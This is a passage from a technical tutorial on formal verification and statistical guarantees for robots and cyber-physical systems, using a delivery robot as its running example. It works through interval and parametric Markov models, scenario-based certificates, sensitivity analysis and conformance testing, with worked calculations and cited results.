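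If brakes fade as they heat up, the average collision probability measured in testing can be accurate for the tests but wrong for deployment. Suppose the probability is 0.0005 with cool brakes and 0.006 with hot ones, and the brakes are hot in one test step out of 11. The average is then 0.001, the same as in the model. On longer routes where the brakes are hot half the time, it is 0.00325. Testers can look for this effect by comparing early and late steps. If they can't observe the relevant state, none of the methods that Kueffner and colleagues discuss applies.

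Changing the policy causes a similar problem. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, an agent's actions influence the data it collects, and a new policy visits a different mix of states. Intervals for the robot's three-state chain describe one policy, so testers have to collect new data for them after retraining. Intervals for each action in an MDP remain valid, but they may be very wide in states the old policy avoided.

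### Sampling whole environments

The *scenario approach* treats each environment, such as a day with its weather and crowds, as one sample. Suppose testers find the robot's collision rate on N independently chosen days and note the worst. The probability that none of these days is among the worst 10% of all possible days is 0.9ᴺ, which is below 1% for N = 44. Testing 44 days therefore gives at least 99% confidence that at most 10% of days are worse than the worst day tested. Lowering the 10% to 1% at the same confidence takes 459 days.

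In Campi and Garatti's general form of the method, engineers optimise a quantity subject to one constraint per sample. The theory gives an upper bound on the probability that the solution would violate a new sample's constraint. Engineers don't need to know how likely each environment is, but the new environment must come from the same distribution as the samples.

Testers rarely know the exact collision rate on any day, so they are uncertain both about which environment comes next and about how the policy performs in each sampled one. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) cover both uncertainties with a single guarantee in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. They train a policy on one set of environments and test it on another. For each test environment, they turn recorded runs into an interval MDP and compute the policy's worst-case performance. The lowest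 of these figures is the guaranteed performance, and a theorem gives an upper bound on the *risk*, which is the probability that the policy performs worse than this in a new environment.

In the experiments, each interval MDP had a 0.01% chance of being wrong. With 300 test environments, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 3%, more than the 1% error that Schnitzer and colleagues allowed overall. Their theorem therefore allows for a few wrong interval MDPs and raises the risk bound to compensate.

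| Task | Worst true probability of success | Guaranteed probability | Bound on the risk | Share of 1,000 new environments below the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight | 0.7110 | 0.7100 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.5949 | 0.5900 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.7854 | 0.7767 | 2.7% | 0.4% |

If the performance in each environment were known exactly, 300 environments would give a risk bound of 1.5%, so the second layer of uncertainty raises the bound only a little here. Engineers can also ignore the worst results to guarantee higher performance. For the drone, ignoring the worst five raises the risk bound to 5.2%.

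The results required up to a million runs in each environment. At one minute per run, a real drone would take about 570 years to complete a million runs in each of the 300 test environments, so the runs have to come from a simulator. The guarantee then covers new environments drawn from the simulator's distribution, and it doesn't limit how badly the policy performs in the remaining 2.7% of environments.

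### Random noise and unknown constants

Some unknowns have no meaningful distribution to sample from. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) consider a drone that flies in random wind and has a fixed but unknown mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. They sample the wind but require the guarantee to hold for every mass in that range.

For each wind sample, the software computes a box containing every next state that some permitted mass could produce. It then counts how many boxes lie completely inside a given cell and how many at least touch it. The scenario approach turns the first count into a lower bound on the probability of entering the cell, and Hoeffding's inequality turns the second into an upper bound. A union bound extends the confidence from individual intervals to the whole interval MDP.

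Suppose 900 of 1,000 boxes lie inside the cell and another 50 overlap its edge. With more wind samples, the interval would narrow toward 0.90 to 0.95 but no further. The remaining width comes from not knowing the drone's mass, so engineers would have to weigh the drone to reduce it.

Badings and colleagues compared their robust controllers with ones designed for a mass of exactly one kilogram. When the real mass was at either end of the permitted range, 6% of the controllers designed for one kilogram fell below their guaranteed success rate in simulation. All the robust controllers met their guarantees, even when the mass was somewhat outside the range. The experiment used almost no wind, to isolate the effect of the mass. The method assumes dynamics that are linear in position, speed and control, which fits a simple drone model better than a robot among pedestrians.

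### Learning the dynamics themselves

If engineers don't have equations for the motion, they can learn them from data. *Gaussian process regression* fits a function to noisy measurements and returns a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at every point x. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, use it to build an interval MDP. Their method rests on an existing theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

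|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

at every point in the region, where f is the true function. The software predicts where each cell's points will move, enlarges the predicted area by the possible error, and checks which cells the result touches.

The multiplier β depends on a constant B, an assumed limit on the true function's *norm*, which roughly measures how large and wiggly the function is. B can't be calculated from the measurements, because the function may wiggle between the measured points. Braking on a sidewalk can easily violate the assumption, because grip changes abruptly at the edge of a patch of ice. A smooth curve through measurements on both sides predicts intermediate grip near the edge, where the error bound may be far too small.

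Jackson and colleagues propose calculating B, the bound on the function's norm, from the function's largest value, which engineers can estimate if they know how fast the function can change. However, their formula can't be right in general, because the norm of a function that oscillates between −1 and 1 can grow without limit as the oscillation gets faster, while the formula keeps giving the same B. Engineers therefore need a separate physical argument for B, and the reliability of the guarantee depends on that argument.

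### From a conditional proof to an overall figure

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of failure is at most one in a million if all the intervals are right, and that the intervals have 99.9% confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula for combining a calculated risk with doubt about the argument behind it. If X is the failure and A means that the argument is sound, then

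P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

The proof gives only P(X | A). If nothing is known about the system when an interval is wrong, P(X | not A) could be as high as 1, and the total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 1 × 0.001 = 0.001001,

or about one in a thousand. If engineers can show that a wrong interval would still leave the failure probability below one in a thousand, the total falls to about two in a million. This may be realistic, since an interval that misses the true value often misses it only slightly, but it needs its own justification.

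Higher statistical confidence is cheap. In a test without failures, cutting the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in two million takes only 2.1 times as many steps. Even with the same data, a higher confidence level can improve the overall figure. For the robot's 20 collisions and 1,980 arrivals in 20,000 steps, the results are:

| Confidence in the limits | Worst-case collision rate | Overall limit if a wrong interval means certain collision |
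|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 99.9% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 99.99% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

This calculation treats 99% confidence as a 99% probability that the limits are right. That is reasonable before the test, when it describes how often the method gives wrong limits. After the test, the probability also depends on what else people know about the robot. Suppose a company runs the 2,301-step test on 1,000 designs, of which 990 have a collision probability just above 0.002 and ten have one of 0.001. About ten of the bad designs pass by luck, along with one of the good ones. Roughly nine out of ten certified designs are over the limit, although each certificate correctly states the test's confidence as 99%.

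The method of Jackson and colleagues mixes the two ideas in another way. In their systems, randomness affects only the measurements, and the motion itself is fixed but unknown, but doubt about the learned function still enters the interval MDP as a transition probability. If a robot in the MDP has at least a 95% chance of leaving a cell at each step, it eventually leaves with probability 1. But if the learned function is wrong in that cell, the real robot may stay forever, so the data support only 95% confidence that it will leave.

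More data can't remove doubts about the rest of the argument. Ord and colleagues divide an argument's soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. For the robot, the model part includes the list of states and the match between test and deployment, and the calculations include the verification software. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal got the scrutiny of the leading ones. They also think it plausible that one in a thousand simple calculations contains an error. These are rough comparisons from other fields, but they suggest that a claim of one in a million needs more support than a single proof. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is wrong hardly matters for the robot's 3% requirement.

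Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is tiny, a flawed argument is more likely to understate the risk than overstate it, because almost any other value is higher. They recommend adding independent arguments, since the conclusion then loses its support only if all of them are flawed. Counting the robot's whole deliveries provides a partly independent argument, which holds even if the robot's states aren't Markov but fails if the test conditions don't match those on the sidewalk.

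## Finding the parameters on which the guarantee depends

Testing is expensive, so engineers need to know which of a model's numbers affect the guarantee most. A *parametric Markov chain* represents such numbers with symbols, called parameters. Its transition probabilities are polynomials in the parameters, such as p or p(1 − p), and several transitions may share a parameter. Giving every parameter a value produces an ordinary Markov chain.

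The delivery robot has two parameters, c and f. At each step of driving, it collides with probability c, arrives with probability f, and keeps driving with probability 1 − c − f.

### The collision rate as a formula

With these symbols, the earlier equation for the collision rate x becomes

x = c + (1 − c − f)x,

which gives x = c/(c + f). Researchers call this formula the *solution function*. At the estimated values, c = 0.001 and f = 0.099, it gives the proven 1%.

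A partial derivative measures how fast x changes when one parameter changes and the other stays fixed:

∂x/∂c = f/(c + f)² = 0.099/0.01 = 9.9

∂x/∂f = −c/(c + f)² = −0.001/0.01 = −0.1

If c rises by 0.0001, the collision rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points. The same rise in f lowers it by only 0.001 points.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because f is 99 times as large as c. A 10% error in either one changes the collision rate by about a tenth of its value. The importance of each error therefore depends on how accurately engineers know each number. In a test of 20,000 steps, the typical random error is about 0.00022 for c and 0.0021 for f. Multiplying these by the derivatives gives errors of 0.22 and 0.02 percentage points in the collision rate, so uncertainty about collisions matters ten times as much. Extra effort should go into tests that reveal more about collisions, such as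 staged hazards on a closed course, rather than into timing deliveries more precisely.

### The region where the requirement holds

Engineers can also start from the requirement and work out which parameter values satisfy it. For the robot, c/(c + f) ≤ 0.03 is equivalent to

c ≤ (3/97)f.

The robot passes if c is at most 0.00306 when f = 0.099, or at most 0.00247 when f = 0.08. If new data change the estimates, engineers can check without a new proof whether the new values are still in the region where the robot passes.

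Parameters can also describe the surroundings. Suppose the collision probability is 0.0005 per step on ordinary sidewalk and 0.0055 beside glass shopfronts, and a fraction g of the steps are beside glass. Then c = 0.0005 + 0.005g. With f = 0.099, the robot passes if g is at most 0.51, provided it encounters glass at a steady rate. This limits where the robot may work, and an operator can check the limit on a map.

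### When a derivative misleads

A derivative describes only small changes. If f fell from 0.099 to 0, the collision rate would rise from 1% to 100%, whereas extrapolating from the derivative with respect to f, −0.1, gives about 2%. The robot already fails the 3% requirement once f drops below 0.0323.

A derivative of zero can be just as misleading, because it can make a parameter that matters look irrelevant. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (Spel, Junges and Katoen, 2019) gives an example in which the probability of reaching a target state is p + (1 − p)². Its derivative, 2p − 1, is zero at p = 0.5. If the target is a failure, the probability of failure is 0.75 at p = 0.5, but 0.79 at p = 0.3 and 0.91 at p = 0.9.

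The probability may also jump, as with the parked robot's brake. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the probability of reaching the target is p for every p below 1, but 0 at p = 1. This jump can't be detected from the derivatives at values of p below 1.

### Formulas for larger models

For larger models, software usually finds the solution function by *state elimination*. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) describes the method. To remove a state, the software multiplies the probability of entering it by the probability of each way out, and adds the results as direct transitions. If the state can return to itself, the software first divides the state's other outgoing probabilities by 1 minus the probability of returning. In the robot model, driving leads back to driving with probability 1 − c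 − f, so the software only has to divide c by c + f.

The formulas can become very long. If a mission has n steps and step i fails with its own probability xᵢ, the probability of success is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). Multiplied out, this has 2ⁿ terms, or more than a billion for 30 steps. Some large models still have manageable formulas. Jansen and colleagues mention an electronic circuit with about 300,000 states whose formula has 4,640 terms and took about 90 seconds to compute.

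In *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains*, Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025) show that a compact form always exists. It is a list of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results and ends with one division. Its length grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The derivatives have compact forms too. A compact form makes it quick to compute the failure probability for one set of parameter values, but proving that a whole region of values is safe remains hard in general.

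### Parameter lifting

The usual way to check a region is *parameter lifting*, which *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced. It has three steps:

1. Give each state its own copy of every parameter, so that the copies can take different values.
2. Compute the worst case over all these values, as for an interval model.
3. If the result is too high, split the region into smaller ones and check each separately.

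The first step can only add possibilities, so any bound it gives is safe. It also discards the links between states, which is why the interval model of the courtyard gate gave 0.81 instead of 0.25. Splitting a parameter's range restores the links gradually, because two copies of the parameter can't differ much within a narrow range.

Heck and colleagues give an example that amounts to three steps in a row with probabilities p, 1 − p and q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. If reaching the end counts as a failure, the true maximum failure probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 17.5%. Suppose the requirement is that this probability stay below 20%.

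| Range of p | Upper bound on failure | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29.4% | No |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 19.6% | Yes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 25.2% | No |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21.0% | No |
| 0.4 to 0.45 | 0.45 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 18.9% | Yes |
| 0.45 to 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.7 = 19.3% | Yes |

The range from 0.5 to 0.6 gives the same figures as 0.4 to 0.5, so splitting it once more completes the proof.

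The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters, unless the links between states have little effect. Heck and colleagues reduce the need for splitting by first merging steps that share a parameter. In the example, the steps with probabilities p and 1 − p become one step with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A single calculation then gives the exact maximum of 17.5%. On one benchmark, merging let their software verify a model with 100 parameters within two seconds, while the version without merging ran out of time with five parameters. The gain varied, and on some regions of another benchmark the version without merging was faster.

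Splitting is unnecessary for a parameter if raising it always moves the failure probability in the same direction. The robot's collision rate rises with c and falls with f everywhere, so the worst point of any rectangle is the corner with the highest c and the lowest f. For the intervals used earlier, that corner is c = 0.002 and f = 0.08, where the collision rate is again 2.44%.

Spel and colleagues look for such parameters without computing the solution function. Their algorithm tries to rank the states by their probability of reaching the target, in an order that holds for every permitted parameter value. For the robot, the order from lowest to highest is *arrived*, *driving*, *collided*. Raising c only moves probability from *driving* to *collided*, so it can't lower the collision rate. The algorithm returns "unknown" if it finds no suitable order, or if raising a parameter shifts probability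 toward higher-ranked states in one state and toward lower-ranked states in another. It can't always succeed quickly, because the general problem is as hard as verifying a region.

### Differentiating a worst case

Computing a derivative at one point doesn't require the formula. Differentiating the robot's equation with respect to c gives

x′ = 1 − x + (1 − c − f)x′,

so x′ = (1 − x)/(c + f) = 0.99/0.1 = 9.9. In a larger model, the same step produces a system of linear equations with one unknown per state.

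Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, extended this to models with uncertain probabilities. In these models, the parameters determine the limits on the probabilities. A parameter may be the number of tests, for example, since more tests narrow an interval. The method works as follows:

1. Write the worst-case calculation for all states as one *linear program*, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints.
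2. Solve it and note which limits the worst case reaches.
3. Keep only those limits, which leaves a system of linear equations, and differentiate it.

For the robot's intervals, the derivative of the 2.44% bound is 11.9 with respect to the upper limit on collisions and −0.30 with respect to the lower limit on arrivals. The arrival probability therefore matters three times as much here as at the estimated values. Small changes to the other limits have no effect.

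Sometimes the derivative doesn't exist. For example, the robot's worst case has it keep driving with probability 0.918, which is below the upper limit of 0.9195. If that limit were exactly 0.918, lowering it would reduce the worst-case collision rate, but raising it would have no effect. A tie between two next states can cause a similar problem, because the worst case is then not unique. The solution of the linear program shows both situations.

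### Selecting the most important parameters

A model with 1,000 parameters has 1,000 derivatives, and solving a separate system of linear equations for each is slow. Badings and colleagues therefore find the k largest without computing the rest. They give each parameter a weight between 0 and 1, require the weights to add up to k, and maximise the weighted sum of the derivatives. Because the equations are linear, one system can represent this sum. The sum is largest when the k parameters with the largest derivatives have full weight, so a single linear program identifies them.

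The running times below are in seconds and are for artificial grid worlds. The last two columns exclude the time needed to compute the value itself.

| Probabilities | States | Parameters | Value | All derivatives | Ten most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 80,000 | 1,000 | 26 | 613 | 58 |
| Exact | 320,000 | 10,000 | 134 | about 45,700 (extrapolated) | 831 |
| Exact | 1,280,000 | 1,000 | 903 | about 37,100 (extrapolated) | 1,617 |
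| Intervals | 5,000 | 921 | 30 | 25 | 1.1 |
| Intervals | 20,000 | 1,000 | 340 | 160 | 4.1 |

For interval models, finding the important parameters adds little computation to verification. But verification itself exceeded the one-hour limit on interval grid worlds with 80,000 states and on the exact model with 1,280,000 states and 10,000 parameters.

The speed-ups would be smaller against a better baseline. When only one output matters, such as the collision rate from the starting state, the standard *adjoint method* computes all the derivatives by solving one extra linear system. For a model with exact probabilities, the solution is the expected number of visits to each state. Each derivative is then the sum over all states of the expected visits times the parameter's effect on a single step from that state. For the robot, the derivative is ten steps of driving times 0.99, or 9.9.

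### Choosing what to measure next

Badings and colleagues illustrate the use of derivatives with a vehicle that delivers a package across five types of terrain and slips on each with an unknown probability. With the estimated probabilities, the trip takes 25.51 steps on average, while the true average is 21.62.

| Terrain | Samples so far | Estimated slip probability | True slip probability | Change in average steps per unit of slip probability | Change in upper bound per extra sample |
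|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Terrain 4 has the greatest effect on the trip, but the vehicle already has 60 samples there. One more sample on terrain 1 should lower the upper bound about 40 times as much as one more on terrain 4. Terrain 3 scores zero because the planned route avoids it, but that would change if a closed road forced a detour.

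In a larger experiment, the researchers let four strategies choose where to sample in a grid world with 100 terrain types and in a drone model with 1,053 parameters. Every parameter began with 100 samples. In each round, a strategy picked one parameter to receive 25 more samples in the grid world, or 250 in the drone model. The strategies were:

- the parameter whose extra samples should improve the bound most, according to the derivatives
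- the parameter with the widest interval
- a parameter chosen uniformly at random
- a random choice that favours parameters with wide intervals in frequently visited states

The derivative strategy approached the true value fastest in both models. This result comes from only two simulated tasks, averaged over ten and five repetitions. Every strategy could also sample any parameter freely, whereas a real robot has to drive to a crossing before it can collect data there. The final bounds aren't certificates, because each interval had only 90% confidence and the permitted error probabilities of 100 intervals add up to far more than 100%.

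### Later methods

Newer methods use sampling to avoid some of these calculations. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, estimate derivatives from simulated runs without storing the whole model. For each run that ends in the target state, they add up the derivatives of the logarithms of the probabilities along it. For the robot's c, a collision contributes 1/0.001 = 1,000, and each step after which the robot keeps driving contributes −1/0.9. The average run has nine such steps, so a run with a collision contributes 990 on average. Runs that end in an arrival count as zero, and one run in 100 ends in a collision, so the average over all runs is 9.9.

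On artificial models with about 260,000 states, an exact solver took more than 200 seconds, while sampling time depended mainly on run length. Sampling also handles continuous states, but it is less suitable for very rare failures. Estimating the robot's derivative to within about 10% takes roughly 10,000 runs, but it would take about 100 billion if the failure probability were one in a billion.

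*PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact formula with a simple polynomial fitted at randomly chosen parameter values. With two parameters and a polynomial of degree two, about 2,800 values are enough for 99.9% confidence that the error stays within a computed margin on 99% of the region. The remaining 1% may contain unsafe values, so this guarantee is weaker than that of parameter lifting, which covers every point.

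A related paper, *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026), uses such polynomials to find regions where any of several requirements may fail, then calculates how many random tests are needed to discover the failures. The polynomials with the formal guarantee could fit the sampled values well but other values badly, so the experiments used a modified fit without that guarantee and checked it on fresh samples.

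For programs with loops, *Polar* (2026) derives formulas for how the average value of a variable changes with an unknown constant.

### Factors that were never parameters

Sensitivity analysis covers only the parameters that engineers put in the model. The robot's formula, c/(c + f), leaves out the possibility that the planning program freezes. If engineers add a freeze as a failure with probability u per step, like the "anything else" state, the derivative with respect to u at u = 0 is 9.9. This is the same as the derivative with respect to the collision probability, so the original analysis omitted a parameter that matters just as much.

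A hidden assumption can matter far more than any parameter on the list. In the earlier example of a crash that happens only if the lidar, brakes and backup system all fail, the crash probability is 10⁻⁹. Its derivative with respect to each part's failure probability is 10⁻⁶, so none of the parts seems important. But its derivative with respect to an omitted parameter, the probability of a power cut that disables all three, is almost exactly 1, a million times larger. A power cut with a probability of one in a million would make a crash about 1,000 times as likely.

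Engineers can therefore turn doubtful assumptions into parameters, even if they believe the true value is zero. They should give each parameter a small positive value instead, because the method of Badings and colleagues assumes that every transition is either always possible or always impossible. Doing so shows how much each suspected factor would matter, but someone still has to think of the factor.

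## Choosing and testing a conformance relation

Nobody can anticipate every factor, but many of those a model omits noticeably affect how the machine behaves. Engineers can drive the delivery robot, record its path and compare the recording with what the model permits. They first have to decide what counts as a match, which means choosing the relation R in the fit premise. That choice determines which proven properties carry over to the real robot.

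### Three relations of increasing strength

A *test case* is a starting state and a sequence of inputs, such as steering and speed commands. A system can respond to the same test case in many ways because of noise and disturbances. Its *outputs* are the quantities that engineers observe, such as position, and a *trace* is the sequence of outputs from one run. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares three conformance relations. All three require the model to permit everything the system can do, but they differ in what "everything" includes.

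| Relation | What the model must reproduce | What carries over | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every output, one time step at a time | Avoiding a region at given times | It stays 0.3 m from the kerb |
| Trace conformance | Every whole sequence of outputs | Temporal properties of outputs | Once on a crossing, it leaves within ten seconds |
| Simulation conformance | Every sequence of states and outputs together | Properties of states | Its brakes stay below 300 °C, although it doesn't report their temperature |

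*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) cites a proof that reachset conformance is both sufficient and necessary for transferring safety properties. It is necessary because, if the system can produce some output at step 7 that the model can't, the safety property "this output does not occur at step 7" holds for the model but not for the system.

Reachset conformance isn't enough for claims about sequences, as a pendulum example from Lützow and colleagues shows. The pendulum hangs at rest until a disturbance shifts it left or right by a small angle a. The disturbance gives it no speed, so the model still has it at the same angle one step later. The reachable angles are therefore −a and a at both steps. Picking one angle from each step gives four sequences, but the modelled pendulum can produce only two of them, because it never switches sides.

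A real device could switch sides, from a to −a, and its angle would still lie in the model's reachable set at each step. This behaviour is therefore compatible with reachset conformance, but the claim "the angle is the same at both steps" would be true of the model and false of the device. Trace conformance rules out this behaviour because the model has no trace that goes from a to −a.

### Closeness in time and value

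All three relations need a model that permits a range of behaviours, but most industrial simulators produce a single trace for each test case, which the real machine never repeats exactly. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore measure how far apart two traces are. They call two traces (τ, ε)-close if every point on either trace can be matched to a point on the other that is less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. If the system switches between modes, such as gears, the matched points must also come after the same number of switches.

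Comparing values only at the same instant would be too strict. If a brake light comes on 0.05 seconds late, its value is completely wrong for 0.05 seconds, although the delay may be harmless.

A proof about one model carries over to a close system if the proven margin is larger than the gap between them. Suppose the modelled robot always stays at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle, and the real robot's trace is within 0.2 metres and 0.1 seconds of the modelled one. Then for any time t, there is a time s, less than 0.1 seconds from t, when the modelled robot is within 0.2 metres of the real robot's position at t. If the obstacle stands still, the real robot is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 metres from it. If the obstacle moves at 2 m/s, it can cover another 0.2 metres between s and t, which reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.1 metres.

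In general, if m is the proven clearance and v is the obstacle's speed, the real clearance is at least

m − ε − vτ.

The robot's own speed doesn't appear in the formula, because the definition already allows the real robot to reach a place slightly earlier or later than the modelled one.

The last 0.1 metres can disappear for other reasons. The robot may get closer to the obstacle between recorded samples. If samples are 0.05 seconds apart and the two approach each other at 3 m/s, the distance can be 0.075 metres smaller than at the nearest sample. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle moves the same way in the model and in reality, but a pedestrian who steps aside for a robot may do so at a different moment if the robot arrives late.

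Deadlines weaken in a similar way. In *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework*, Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos (2014) derive rules for weakening a specification proved for one model so that it holds for a second model derived from the first. For example, if the modelled robot stops within one second of a command, and the gap between the model and the real robot is 0.1 seconds in time and 0.05 m/s in speed, then the real robot slows to less than 0.05 m/s within 1.1 seconds.

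(τ, ε)-closeness doesn't preserve the order of events. Suppose the modelled robot gives a short beep and then, 0.05 seconds later, a short flash of its lights, while the real robot flashes first. With τ = 0.1 seconds, every value on one trace has an exact match on the other, but "it beeps before it flashes" is no longer true. *Skorokhod conformance* is stricter. It retimes the whole trace with a single continuous, always increasing function r(t), and requires |r(t) − t| ≤ τ and |y(t) − y′(r(t))| ≤ ε at every moment, where y and y′ are the two traces. No such retiming can swap the beep and the flash, so the traces still differ by as much as the signals themselves. The margin rule still works, because r(t) gives the nearby moment used in the argument for it.

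Markov models need a relation that compares probabilities. The approximate bisimulation described earlier compares them in both directions, but safety only requires that the model not understate the real robot's danger. An *approximate probabilistic simulation* requires that, for any set of states the robot may enter next, the model's probability of entering states at least as dangerous is at most ε lower than the robot's probability of entering that set. The earlier bound for k steps then limits how far the robot's failure probability can exceed the model's. Suppose a cautious model has a collision probability of 0.002 per step and an arrival probability of 0.098, while the true values are 0.001 and 0.099. The two-way gap is 0.001 per step, but the one-way gap is zero because the model only moves probability from arriving to colliding. The model's overall collision probability of 2% is therefore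 an upper limit for the real robot over any number of steps.

### Finding the uncertainty from data

Few engineers can say in advance how much uncertainty a model needs. Lützow and colleagues calculate it from recorded runs:

1. Take a *nominal model*, such as the textbook equations of a pendulum.
2. Let some of its quantities vary within ranges of unknown width. The pendulum has five: starting angle, starting speed, torque, a disturbance of the angle, and sensor noise.
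3. Require that the model, with these ranges, can reproduce every measurement.
4. Among all the widths that achieve this, choose those that make the reachable sets smallest.

For a linear model, each measurement equals the nominal prediction plus a sum of deviations, each multiplied by its known effect on the output. Each deviation must stay within its range. The size of the reachable sets is also a weighted sum of the widths of these ranges, so the task is a linear program.

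The choice of conformance relation changes only the constraints. For reachset conformance, the software may use a different set of deviations to reproduce each time step. Trace conformance requires one sequence of deviations that reproduces the whole trace. Simulation conformance requires deviations that take the model from each measured state to the next, so engineers must also measure the states.

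For nonlinear models, the program uses a linear approximation, and the method then adds the largest possible approximation error to the model's uncertainty. Lützow and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. When they increased the disturbances sixteenfold, the share of new runs that the simulation-conformant model could reproduce fell from about 90% to 70% without the correction. With the correction, the share was about 96%, but the reachable sets were 7% to 30% larger.

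The *coverage* of a model is the probability that it conforms for a new test case. With d ranges and n test cases, the expected coverage is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

The case d = 1 shows where this comes from. Suppose a model predicts that the robot stops within one metre, and the largest error in n test stops is 0.25 metres, so the range becomes ±0.25 metres. A new stop falls outside this range only if its error is the largest of all n + 1. If all the stops come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the largest error, so the probability that the new stop falls outside is 1/(n + 1). With d ranges, at most d test cases determine the solution, so the probability is at most d/(n + 1).

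This is an average over all the data sets that engineers might have collected, and theirs may be an unlucky one. A stronger bound, which comes from the scenario approach, gives a confidence level. The coverage is at least 1 − q with probability at least

1 − Σ C(n, i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where i runs from 0 to d − 1 and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i test cases out of n. The sum is the chance that fewer than d of the n test cases fall in a region of probability q. For d = 1 it is (1 − q)ⁿ, the same calculation that gave 44 test days earlier.

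The pendulum has five ranges, so 500 traces give at least 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 traces. About 230 traces are enough for 95% coverage with 99% confidence.

### Tests of the method

Lützow and colleagues checked these bounds on a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than its model. For each of the three relations, they built 200 models at each sample size (50, 100, 150 and 200 traces) and tested every model on 1,000 new test cases. Average coverage was always above the bound. Only five of the 2,400 models fell below the bound for 99% confidence, while the theory allows for 24. One reason is that fewer than three test cases usually determined the solution, even when there were five ranges. In a simulation, new test cases come from the same distribution by design, so the experiment tests the mathematics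 and the program but can't show that this assumption holds for a real machine.

The quadrotor shows what the stricter relations cost. Lützow and colleagues built each model from 200 traces and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

| Relation used to build the model | New output traces reproduced | New traces reproduced with their states | Size of reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
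| Trace | 97% | 0% | 1.01 |
| Simulation | 100% | 98% | 1.67 |

The reachset-conformant model reproduced none of the new traces, even though it is meant to contain their individual outputs. Trace conformance made the reachable sets only 1% larger, and its linear program took one second on average instead of nearly seven. Engineers therefore have good reason to choose trace conformance even when their current specification concerns only forbidden regions. Simulation conformance takes more work, which is justified only if the specification involves states that aren't outputs.

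The third test used recorded data from a large KUKA industrial robot arm. Each test case was a random half-second window from one of 34 recorded movements. With 200 windows and seven ranges, the trace-conformant model covered about 98% of new windows, and the bound was 97%. Real data is more convincing than a simulation, but the new windows came from the same 34 movements. For an entirely new movement there are only 34 independent samples, and the formula gives at best 1 − 7/35 = 80%. For the simulation-conformant model, the calculated approximation error grew without limit over several steps because friction changes so steeply near zero speed, so the multi-step results apply only to the linear approximation.

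For the delivery robot, this method needs more trips than simply counting collisions. Suppose engineers prove that the robot never collides in a conformant model of its motion. The real robot can then collide only on trips that the model doesn't cover, so 97% coverage is enough for the 3% requirement. Showing that coverage with five ranges and 99% confidence takes about 385 recorded trips. With counting, 152 trips without a collision support the same claim with the same confidence.

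Engineers can reuse the conformant model. If the city puts up a new barrier, they can check the model against the new forbidden region without repeating the 385 trips, as long as the barrier doesn't change the routes or commands. Abbas and colleagues give further reasons for testing conformance in addition to testing the specification. Some requirements exist only in plain language, a supplier may not disclose enough about a component to verify it formally, and much of what a complex machine does has no specification.

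### Joining conformant parts

Engineers often have to test parts before the whole machine exists. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that reachset conformance survives three kinds of connection:

- **Series.** The outputs of one part are the inputs of the next.
- **Parallel.** Several parts receive the same input, and the machine combines their outputs.
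- **Feedback.** A part's earlier outputs influence its later inputs.

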